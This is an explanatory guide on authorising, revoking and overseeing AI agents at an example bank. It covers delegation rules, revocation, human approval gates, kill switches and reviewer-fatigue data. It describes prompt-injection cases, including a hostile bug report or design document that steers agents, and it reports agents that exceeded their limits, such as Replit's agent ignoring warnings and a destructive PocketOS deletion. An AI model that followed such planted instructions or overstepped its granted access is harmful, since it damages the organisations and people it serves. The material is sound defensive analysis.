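The authority gets narrower and shorter-lived at each hand-over. An instruction hidden in a code comment might steer the search agent, but that agent has no permission to delete code. The ban on further delegation stops it from delegating to another agent whose owner the bank doesn't know. Ibrahim and Li call this ban a depth bound, and also describe delegations that hold only under set conditions, such as inside the company network or after several people have approved.

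The short expiry limits the damage if a revocation arrives late. Services often check a token without asking the sign-in service each time, so they may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for the operations that can still go through. Their number is the agent's call rate multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time the revocation takes to spread. If the search agent makes one call a second and the revocation takes ten seconds to spread, a five-minute token allows up to 310 calls after revocation, and a one-hour token allows up to 3,610.

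An investigator also needs to be able to trace a chain of delegation back to a human. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, the record has to show what someone authorised at each step and under what conditions, not just that a delegation took place. The paper adds that people must decide in advance which actions an agent may never delegate or carry out without review, because an agent that makes these rules during a run is setting its own permissions.

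### The intersection rule

The table of hand-overs assumed that the engineer chose sensible limits. The bank can enforce an upper limit whatever she chooses, by allowing an action only if three sets of permissions all contain it:

**effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's scope**

The symbol ∩ means "what the sets have in common". The user's permissions are what the engineer may do herself. The ceiling is the most that the bank will ever let this agent do, whoever is using it. The task's scope is what the current job calls for. With six permissions, the result for ticket 4812 might look like this:

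| Permission | Engineer | Agent's ceiling | Task's scope | Effective authority | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read payments code | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
| Write drafts in payments code | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
| Read scheduled-job code | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
| Write scheduled-job code | No | Yes | No | **No** | Yes |
| Release payments code | Yes | No | Yes | **No** | Yes |
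| Read customer database | Yes | No | No | **No** | Yes |

The agent can't release the patch, even though the engineer can and the task calls for it, because the bank reserves releases for people. It can't change the scheduled jobs because the engineer isn't allowed to either. If it used the shared service account, it could do all six things, because the programs on that account need all six between them.

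When the patching agent delegates to the search agent, its sub-agent, the bank applies the rule again, starting from the patching agent's effective authority. The search agent's ceiling and task contain only the two reading permissions, so it gets those two. An intersection contains only what all its sets share, so no chain of delegations can add a permission.

Each permission in the sets must pair an operation with a resource. If the bank kept separate lists of operations (read, write) and resources (payments code, customer database), an engineer allowed to write to the code and read the database would also appear to have permission to write to the database.

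The bank has to decide which user a scheduled run acts for, since nobody asks the patching agent to start a scan at 2 a.m. Ibrahim and Li allow agents to act only under a delegation from a person, so the agent's registered owner would have to grant a standing one. The bank should keep that delegation narrow, because the owner may be a senior person with wide permissions. It should also name a successor before the owner leaves, or the scans will stop when her account is closed.

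Ibrahim and Li have built a version of this rule on relational authorisation, which derives permissions from relationships stored in a graph. An agent may open a folder if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open the folder, and if it has an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. When someone removes a link from the graph, the next check fails, so nobody has to wait for a token to expire. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, every permission an agent receives traces back to a person who has that permission, and that adding agents does not change people's own access.

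Ibrahim and Li tested the system's speed by running 1,000 operations on each of 13 synthetic datasets modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the largest with about 786,000 relationships. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds, but a minority of slow checks made the average up to 2.2 times as long as without agents. That is fast enough for the bank's code repository, but the tests didn't measure how many attacks the system stops. The proof also assumes that every access goes through the checkpoint and that the graph is correct. If an administrator has given the engineer too much access, the agent can inherit it.

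The rule also doesn't show whether the task needed its scope. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with the choice of a plan. The patching agent could find out what uses the routine by reading code or by downloading a month of live payment records. If it chooses the download, it needs access to those records only because of its plan, since it could do the task without them. The bank should ask for a plan that fits the permissions already granted before it considers granting more.

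The rule also applies to each action separately. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent buy one item, and the agent passes that permission to two purchasing agents. Each buys one item and stays within its limit, but the user gets two. To prevent this, an agent has to reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it. If the request then times out, the reservation has to stay in place until someone finds out whether the purchase went through.

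### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write in a directory that also held billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. The confused deputy problem arises when a program acts for a less privileged party and uses its own permissions where it should have used the requester's.

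An agent on a broad service account can let people do things they aren't permitted to do. Suppose a contractor at the bank has permission to read the payments code and nothing else. He asks the patching agent to release a draft. The release system receives the request from the automation account, which has permission to release code, and carries it out. The contractor hasn't broken into anything and may not know he exceeded his permissions. Under the intersection rule, his permissions are one of the three sets, so the agent can only read the payments code when acting for him. The release system rejects the request, even if he gets the model to request the release by saying it is urgent.

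The intersection rule is less effective against prompt injection by an outsider, a threat that Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call highly realistic in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. If the engineer starts the run and the agent then reads a hostile bug report, its requests still reach the bank's systems as requests on the engineer's behalf. The attacker can therefore misuse any permission in the effective authority. On ticket 4812, the attacker could make the agent write a malicious draft, but not release it or read the customer database.

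Dividing the work among agents with different permissions can narrow this further. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a user, Alice, delegates to a planning agent, which lets one agent read a design document and another write to the code repository. The document contains an instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading agent may well try to follow it, but fails because it has no access to the repository.

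This defence can still fail if the hostile instruction survives in the reading agent's report to the planning agent. If the planning agent then asks the coding agent to push the code, every delegation in the chain is valid. Zhou and Zhang propose recording which decisions each source may influence. For example, a trusted directory may supply the address of a recipient the user has already approved, but a retrieved document may not add a recipient. Limiting the form of a reply doesn't help much, because a source that can answer only "yes" or "no" still has too much power if the question is whether to send a confidential draft outside the organisation.

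According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST also says that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separation between policy and agent, and deterministic access decisions. "Deterministic" means that ordinary code makes the decision, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. If a second model judged each request instead, a persuasive bug report could mislead that model too.

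### Withdrawing a delegation

When the bank withdraws one delegation, it has to work out which other agents lose authority. Suppose the search agent works for both the patching agent and the ticket-summarising agent, and passes some searches to an indexing agent at an outside supplier. The bank then withdraws the patching agent's delegation to the search agent. A system that cuts off the search agent and everything below it would break the ticket summaries, even though the ticket-summarising agent's delegation is still valid. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, occurs when the supplier's agent should also lose authority but keeps it because the bank's system can track only the bank's own agents.

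VERA defines the correct result on a graph in which each delegation is an arrow. If G is the graph, e the delegation that the bank withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents connected by some path to an original source of authority, then the agents that lose their authority are

**reach(G) \ reach(G without e)**

The backslash means "except". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it includes the withdrawn delegation. In the bank's case, no agent loses its authority, because the ticket-summarising agent's delegation still supports both the search agent and the supplier's agent.

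If the bank withdraws both delegations at once, the search agent and the supplier's agent should lose their authority. But a system that calculates each withdrawal separately finds another valid path each time, so it cuts off neither agent. This error is most likely during an incident, when the security team withdraws many delegations together. In almost 40,000 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs, separate calculation missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21 percent of cases.

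Liu and colleagues also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents, covering 25 combinations of workflow and input with 20 runs each. Thirteen of the combinations contained a shared agent. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid delegation, VERA kept the agent working, whereas cutting off the whole branch stopped it. These perfect scores mostly confirm that the software computes the definition correctly, since the results are judged against that same definition. The share of combinations with shared agents is more informative, but the workflows were controlled examples rather than a company's live traffic.

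VERA assumes that one valid path is enough. A bank that requires two approvals for a delegation would need a different formula. VERA also assumes that the organisations involved don't sign contradictory records, and it doesn't specify how news of a revocation reaches everyone.

Even a correct list of agents doesn't stop work that is already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes the token and detects that the agent's process has ended. But a queue has already accepted a message from that agent, and another program later acts on it. At the bank, that later action could be a scheduled test run or a release that was waiting for a quiet hour.

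Zhu and Wang propose giving the original grant of authority a version number. To shut a task down, the organisation retires the current version so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could still act then sets up a fence, a check that refuses further work under the old version. The services report what they accepted before the fence went up, and the controller accounts for messages still travelling between services. The controller declares the task's authority ended only if all the reports are complete and consistent. If a service doesn't reply, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't turn it into a success. A shared agent may continue under another valid delegation, but the system must explicitly move its work to that delegation. Otherwise, work from the withdrawn task could continue under the other delegation's authority.

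In the tests, runs with fences rejected a late action, while runs that only cancelled the task, or retired the version without setting up fences, still accepted it. All 17 outcomes matched those the researchers had specified beforehand, but the tests used no real outside services. The method needs services that can set up a fence or report their status, and many of the bank's suppliers may offer neither. It also can't undo a release or recall an email. The bank has to check such actions before they happen, because revocation will come too late.

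### Permissions that depend on current evidence

An agent's authority can lose its justification even if its permissions haven't expired or been withdrawn. Suppose the bank allows the patching agent to write drafts because it did well in tests on the payments code, and the provider then replaces the model behind it. The test results are still accurate for the old model, but they no longer justify the permission.

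*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to evidence for claims such as "this agent writes safe patches for the payments service". The system checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and, separately, whether it applies to present conditions. The organisation's policy states how much authority each claim justifies when its evidence passes both checks. New evidence can restore or extend authority, but never beyond a ceiling that a person has set. If the patching agent's model changed, for example, the agent might be limited to read-only access until it passed the tests again.

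Each change in an agent's authority raises a version number. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Market conditions then move outside those in which the agent was evaluated, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to version 42. A checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the queued order because it was authorised under version 41, even though nobody has edited a policy or revoked a token.

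Shajari tested this in one simulated trading system, using scenarios to check whether the mechanism reduced and restored authority and blocked outdated orders as designed. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but not that the policy sets the right amount of authority or that the approach suits other fields. The approach also depends on the organisation noticing when a model changes. If the provider alters a model without telling the bank, the version number stays the same and the old permissions remain. The checkpoint also has to sit directly in front of the system that carries out the action, because a check when the agent first makes its request can't catch an order that becomes outdated while it waits.

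The bank can apply a simpler version of the idea without research software. It can record the model version, tools and tests it used to set each agent's ceiling, and return the agent to read-only access when any of them changes.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Much of this research consists of prototypes, so a bank wanting something more settled would probably turn to NIST. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the starting point is that organisations should treat agents as identifiable entities rather than as anonymous automation on shared credentials. The concept paper's questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task, and whether its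 permissions should adapt in real time.

NIST intends to build on existing standards where it can. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists among the candidates OAuth, OpenID Connect, which handles sign-in, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities. NIST's project excludes systems that only generate text or look up documents.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles shaped by more than 600 responses to the concept paper. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. What an agent is allowed to do should be kept separate from what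 it decides to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST (2026) had finalised guidelines in September to help organisations prevent attackers from obtaining tokens.

The principles support giving agents their own identities rather than borrowed logins or shared accounts, but they aren't a specification a bank could give a supplier. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, which Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards to agentic AI* describes as example implementations built in NIST's laboratories from commercially available products.

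The bank can improve its three agents without waiting for the guide. It can give the patching agent its own identity and an eight-hour delegation for each ticket, and move the developer's coding assistant into a container without the cloud token. The ticket-summarising agent is more difficult because its supplier controls its identity. The bank can ask whether the supplier's product accepts short-lived tokens that name both the agent and the person it is acting for. If it doesn't, the bank should give that agent a separate account that can only read incoming reports and write summaries, so that the log at least shows which agent acted.

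## Planning human oversight

The patching agent can now act only under its own identity and within limits set by the bank, but it can still write a faulty patch and request its release. The bank needs people to decide on these requests and to notice if the agent goes wrong between them. EU law prescribes parts of this oversight for certain uses of AI. The bank has to work out the rest, including whether its staff have enough time for it.

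### Legal duties

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. One group of these, listed in Annex III, covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that repairs software probably isn't in this group, but one that the bank used to assess loan applicants or score its developers' performance would probably be high-risk. The same model could run all three agents, so the bank has to classify each use separately.

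Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider is whoever develops the system, which could be a software vendor or the bank itself. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

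Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. The closest it comes is its rule for remote biometric identification, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Even this rule allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior analyst who can flag a strange loan decision but needs three signatures to suspend the system would arguably lack the authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must report a serious incident to the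 provider immediately, and then to the authorities.

The article also requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Organisations must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law, and keeps the logs as part of its records under that law. It must still assign competent people and give the notices.

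None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. A bank that buys a loan-assessment agent today should still ask for usable logs and a stop function, because it may well still be using the product in December 2027.

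In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They list human oversight among the controls an institution should apply in proportion to its risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that an institution assessing risk should consider how much autonomy a system has, and that its AI inventory should name the accountable people. Institutions need the inventory and the risk assessments from 7 October 2027. Human oversight is part of the second phase, due by 7 October 2028, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026).

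The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. It has already published a white paper on a framework called SAFR, which defines how agent actions are authorised, what triggers human oversight and what the institution records at each decision, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. In the United States, FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that the brokerage firms it supervises consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them, but leaves those decisions to the firms. A bank can therefore expect to write its own oversight plan and to have a supervisor ask for it.

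### Four forms of oversight

The bank can require approval before every action or only before consequential ones. It can also let the agent work while someone monitors it with the power to stop it, or review the work afterwards. These forms fail in different places:

| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | A command that a careful reader would recognise as harmful | Harm spread over several innocent-looking steps; whatever a tired reviewer clicks past |
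| Approval before consequential actions | A bad release, deletion or payment, if it is on the bank's list | Harm from actions that the bank rated as minor |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Endless loops, unusual volumes, work outside the task | Actions that finish before anyone can react |
| Review afterwards | Slow faults and patterns across many runs | Nothing in principle, but it comes too late for irreversible harm |

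The salary routine from the earlier example would have been difficult for all four kinds of oversight to catch. With approval before every action, an employee would have approved a series of searches and then a deletion that the searches seemed to justify. Somebody monitoring the run would have seen one small deletion followed by passing tests, which is also what a good run looks like. A gate on the release would have helped only if the approver had asked the team that runs the scheduled jobs. A weekly review of all deleted routines might have found the mistake before the 28th, since the damage came weeks after the release.

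In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the cloud service carried out the command immediately, so monitoring could not have prevented the deletion and a review could only have started the recovery. An approval gate on deletions could have stopped it.

The bank's rating of each action already shows which actions need an approval gate. The gate should be ordinary code outside the agent, like the bank's other access checks, and should hold the action until a person answers.

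An approver also needs enough information to judge the request. For the release on ticket 4812, the request should show the exact change, the system it affects, how to undo it, and at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a test that loads last month's salary file. The approval should cover only that change, so if the agent edits the patch afterwards, the new version needs its own approval. If nobody answers by the deadline, the request should lapse rather than count as approved.

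### A stop procedure that works

Monitoring prevents harm only if the person watching can stop the agent. According to the news site MeriTalk (2026), Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told a US government technology conference in October 2026 that employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch". He also recommended putting controls outside the agent and its model. A stop order typed into the chat doesn't meet this recommendation because it reaches the model as more text, and SaaStr's repeated warnings didn't stop Replit's agent.

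At the example bank, a working procedure could run like this:

1. An alert goes off when the agent calls a system outside its ticket, or deletes more files in a minute than any normal patch would.
2. The employee on call stops the agent without asking a manager. The bank has told her in writing that she won't be in trouble for a false alarm.
3. The gateway in front of the bank's systems refuses the agent's calls. The bank withdraws its delegations, including those it passed to other agents.
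4. Engineers cancel work that the agent has left in queues, such as a release waiting for the night.
5. They complete or roll back anything half-finished, and save the logs.
6. A named person, who isn't the one under pressure to close the tickets, decides when the agent may run again.

The fifth step corresponds to the "safe state" in Article 14. If the agent stops halfway through converting a table of payment records, some records will be in the new format and the rest in the old, and the payments service may not be able to read either set reliably. Stopping the agent could then cause the outage that the stop button was meant to prevent. The bank avoids this by allowing the agent to make only changes that either complete fully or have no effect.

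Response time also matters. If the agent makes one call a second and the on-call employee needs 15 minutes to see the alert, log in and decide, the agent makes 900 calls in that time. A five-minute token can allow another 310 calls after a revocation, bringing the total to as many as 1,210. An automatic cut-off on the clearest alerts would prevent most of the first 900 calls, but it would also interrupt some runs. The bank should rehearse the whole procedure, at least once at night, and check that staff can continue patching by hand while the agent is off.

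Stopping an agent quickly can't restore a database it has already deleted. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI, quoted in a Business Standard article on how companies limit their agents, sees the kill switch as a last line of defence and considers limiting the damage from a wrong decision a bigger challenge. That seems right, so the bank should never extend an agent's permissions on the grounds that somebody could always switch it off.

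### The capacity sum

Oversight takes time, so the bank should calculate how much before it chooses a form of oversight. Suppose its agents make 600 approval requests a day and an employee spends 45 seconds on each. Reviewing them takes 7.5 hours, a full working day without a break. If 2 of the 600 requests are harmful and reviewers catch 70 percent of harmful requests, they approve an average of 0.6 harmful requests a day. If catching one harmful request doesn't affect the chance of catching the other, reviewers approve at least one on 51 percent of days (1 − 0.7²).

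The requests won't arrive evenly either. If half of them come within two hours in the morning, one employee has 3.75 hours of review work to do in that time, so they fall behind and the agents wait. The employee is then tempted to spend only 20 seconds on each request.

Now suppose the bank gates only the 30 irreversible actions and gives each one 5 minutes, which takes 2.5 hours. Whether this also reduces harm depends on how many of the harmful actions are irreversible. The table below is based on the assumptions that one of the two daily harmful actions is irreversible and that reviewers who have five minutes per action catch 90 percent of the harmful ones.

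| Plan | Staff hours a day | Irreversible harmful actions that pass | Reversible harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 600, 45 seconds each | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Approve 30 irreversible actions, 5 minutes each | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Approve all 600, 5 minutes each | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the narrower gate, more harmful actions pass in total (1.1 a day against 0.6), but fewer of them are irreversible. The bank is better off only if it finds and undoes the reversible ones in time, and it can use the five hours it has saved to do this. Random sampling would be a poor use of that time, because an employee who checks 30 of the other 570 actions has about a 5 percent chance of picking a particular harmful one. A sample is still useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, but to find individual mistakes, the bank needs tests and alerts that cover every action.

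Carefully approving every request would take more than six employees doing nothing else for eight hours a day, as the last row of the table shows. A bank could pay for this, but it would have to find people who can read an agent's requests all day and stay alert.

### How people oversee coding agents

The 70 percent in the sum looks optimistic beside the available data, most of which comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, its coding agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed records of interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more frequent, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent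 among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The data are consistent with that, but they don't show that anyone is watching for danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32 percent, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An engineer who interrupts because the agent has misunderstood her code may still overlook a command that sends the code to an outsider.

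The trend has other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product more than those who gave up after ten.

Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls made by customers' own agents. About 73 percent appeared to have any human involvement, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was visible in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where an agent can make more mistakes. These ratings probably overstate human involvement, since Claude sometimes reported a person where manual checks found none, but customers may also review the work later in ways Anthropic can't see. At 0.8 percent,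 the bank's 600 requests would contain about 5 irreversible actions. The bank counts 30 because it treats every release to the payments service as irreversible.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence on whether people catch dangerous commands. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but that figure alone proves little, because most prompts are for safe commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded the tester's answer.

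Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

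If the bank's reviewers performed like these testers, 1.7 of its 2 harmful requests would get through each day instead of 0.6. They might do better, because the bank's engineers know the payments service and would have to repair it. The testers were working in an artificial environment, with no project of their own to lose and no reason to expect an attack. Anthropic also sells the product whose new default setting the study supports, and its announcement doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the testers' decline over the session. That decline is the most worrying result for the bank, since its reviewer would face 600 prompts in a day rather than 50.

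Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who uses which mode.

Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than constant prompts. He also notes that it missed 11 percent of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In his example, the agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He doesn't see how an automated check could recognise this, and prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything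 worth stealing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

Two other numbers in the announcement are useful for designing the gates. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, but only 3 percent of requests for single actions. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently think about plans, which can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in single commands. If the patching agent had first stated that it would search only the payments code, the engineer might have asked about the scheduled jobs.

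Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Employees who find the prompts tiresome can switch them off, so the bank should set the mode centrally, which Claude Code lets administrators do. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would email Enterprise plan administrators before auto mode became their default, so someone at the bank should read those emails.

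### Review load after a company adopts AI

A permission prompt takes seconds to read. Code review, in which a colleague examines a proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the main code, is slower and closer to the check the bank would want before a release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to code review at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

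The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

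The quality measures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. say this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The salary routine, for example, would have counted as a success in these figures until the 28th. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have done the job just as well, but these measures can't establish either.

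The study's design also limits what it shows about review. To estimate how AI affected output, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They had no such comparison for the company-wide review figures, which only describe how one firm changed over time. That firm put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new code repositories, so its figures may not apply to, for example, a bank with a payments system from the 1990s. Reviewers who approve a change without comment may also have read it carefully. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review, which suggests a general shortage of reviewers rather than neglect of the AI's work in particular.

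Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people seem to account for it. Among those who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 percent. These people already had less review than others, and they now produce more code.

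*On Autopilot?* (2026) looks at how well contributors know the code they change. When developers worked with AI, most of their changes closed without an explicit review. Among these developers, those with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The pattern was reversed for human-only work. The bank's patching agent owns no code and works across many teams, so its requests should go to the team that maintains the affected service, even if a central reviewer would answer sooner.

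The bank can also measure how often its own reviewers catch harmful requests, rather than rely on the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. From time to time it can insert a fake harmful request, which the gate will never carry out, and see who approves it. A precise estimate would take many tests, because if reviewers catch 14 of 20 fakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. Staff should know that these tests happen, and the bank should use the results to adjust workloads, since a reviewer who misses the 400th request of the day isn't necessarily careless.

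### A person in every loop

Officials disagree about how much human involvement to require. At the conference MeriTalk covered, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, but would restrict their privileges and monitor them continuously.

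There is a good case for Phogat's rule. A rule without exceptions is easy to explain and audit, and it doesn't depend on anyone having rated the actions correctly. The bank's rating could be wrong, and a search that everybody considers harmless can lead to a missed payday. His agency also handles personal and law-enforcement information, where a single disclosure can hurt someone who had no contact with the agent.

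But the rule doesn't say what being in the loop involves. If it means approving 600 requests a day, Anthropic's test suggests that the reviewer would miss most of the problems she was meant to catch, and the bank would have a record of her approving each one she missed. Whether that record makes her or the bank liable is a separate question. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its figures and the review load at He and colleagues' company both suggest that reviewers would stop paying attention well before they reached the last request.

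Rojas's argument also has a weakness, because a shortage of staff doesn't make an unreviewed release any safer. It is a reason to drop the least important reviews, but also a reason to run fewer agents. The bank can instead limit the agents' consequential actions to the number its reviewers have time to check. If the reviewers can spare four hours a day between them, they can spend five minutes on each of 48 actions. When the agents propose 60 releases, 12 of them wait until the next day.

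That limit can change as the bank learns more about its agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), in a report based on interviews with 154 executives, advises organisations to start with human approval and give an agent more autonomy once it has proved reliable, while keeping the option to reduce it again. AWS compares this to probation for a new employee, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. AWS sells the infrastructure that agents run on, so it benefits when organisations give them more autonomy. But its report also warns that some teams stop asking for permission when they have to wait a month to run a two-week experiment, which would leave the bank with agents it doesn't know about.

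A month without mistakes is only limited evidence that an agent is reliable. Suppose the patching agent proposes 30 releases a day for 20 working days, and careful review finds nothing wrong with any of the 600. By a common rule of thumb, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harmful releases is below 3 in 600, or 0.5 percent. A rate just under that limit would still mean about one harmful release every seven working days. The record might justify dropping the approval step for patches that engineers can roll back within minutes, but not for a change to the salary run.

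## What providers require before granting restricted access

The example bank can limit what its agents do on its systems, but it can't make a model write an exploit that the model's safeguards block. The provider can lift some of those safeguards after checking who is asking and why. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run programmes for this, each with its own rules on who may apply and what an approved organisation may do.

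### Deciding whether to apply

Organisations do not need to apply for restricted access to do ordinary secure development. Anthropic's generally available models can review code, patch known issues, triage security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in source code the customer owns, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). OpenAI lists threat modelling (working out how somebody might attack a system), secure code review and patching under standard use. Flynn writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing code, on publicly available models.

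The bank can find out what it is missing by recording the tasks that safeguards block. Suppose its engineers do 400 security tasks in two weeks on a generally available model, and the safeguards stop 30 of them. The engineers finish 11 of these another way. For example, to show that a flaw is real, they ask for a test that fails while the flaw exists instead of an exploit. Another 12 tasks involve analysing malware from suspicious emails, and the last 7 need a working exploit.

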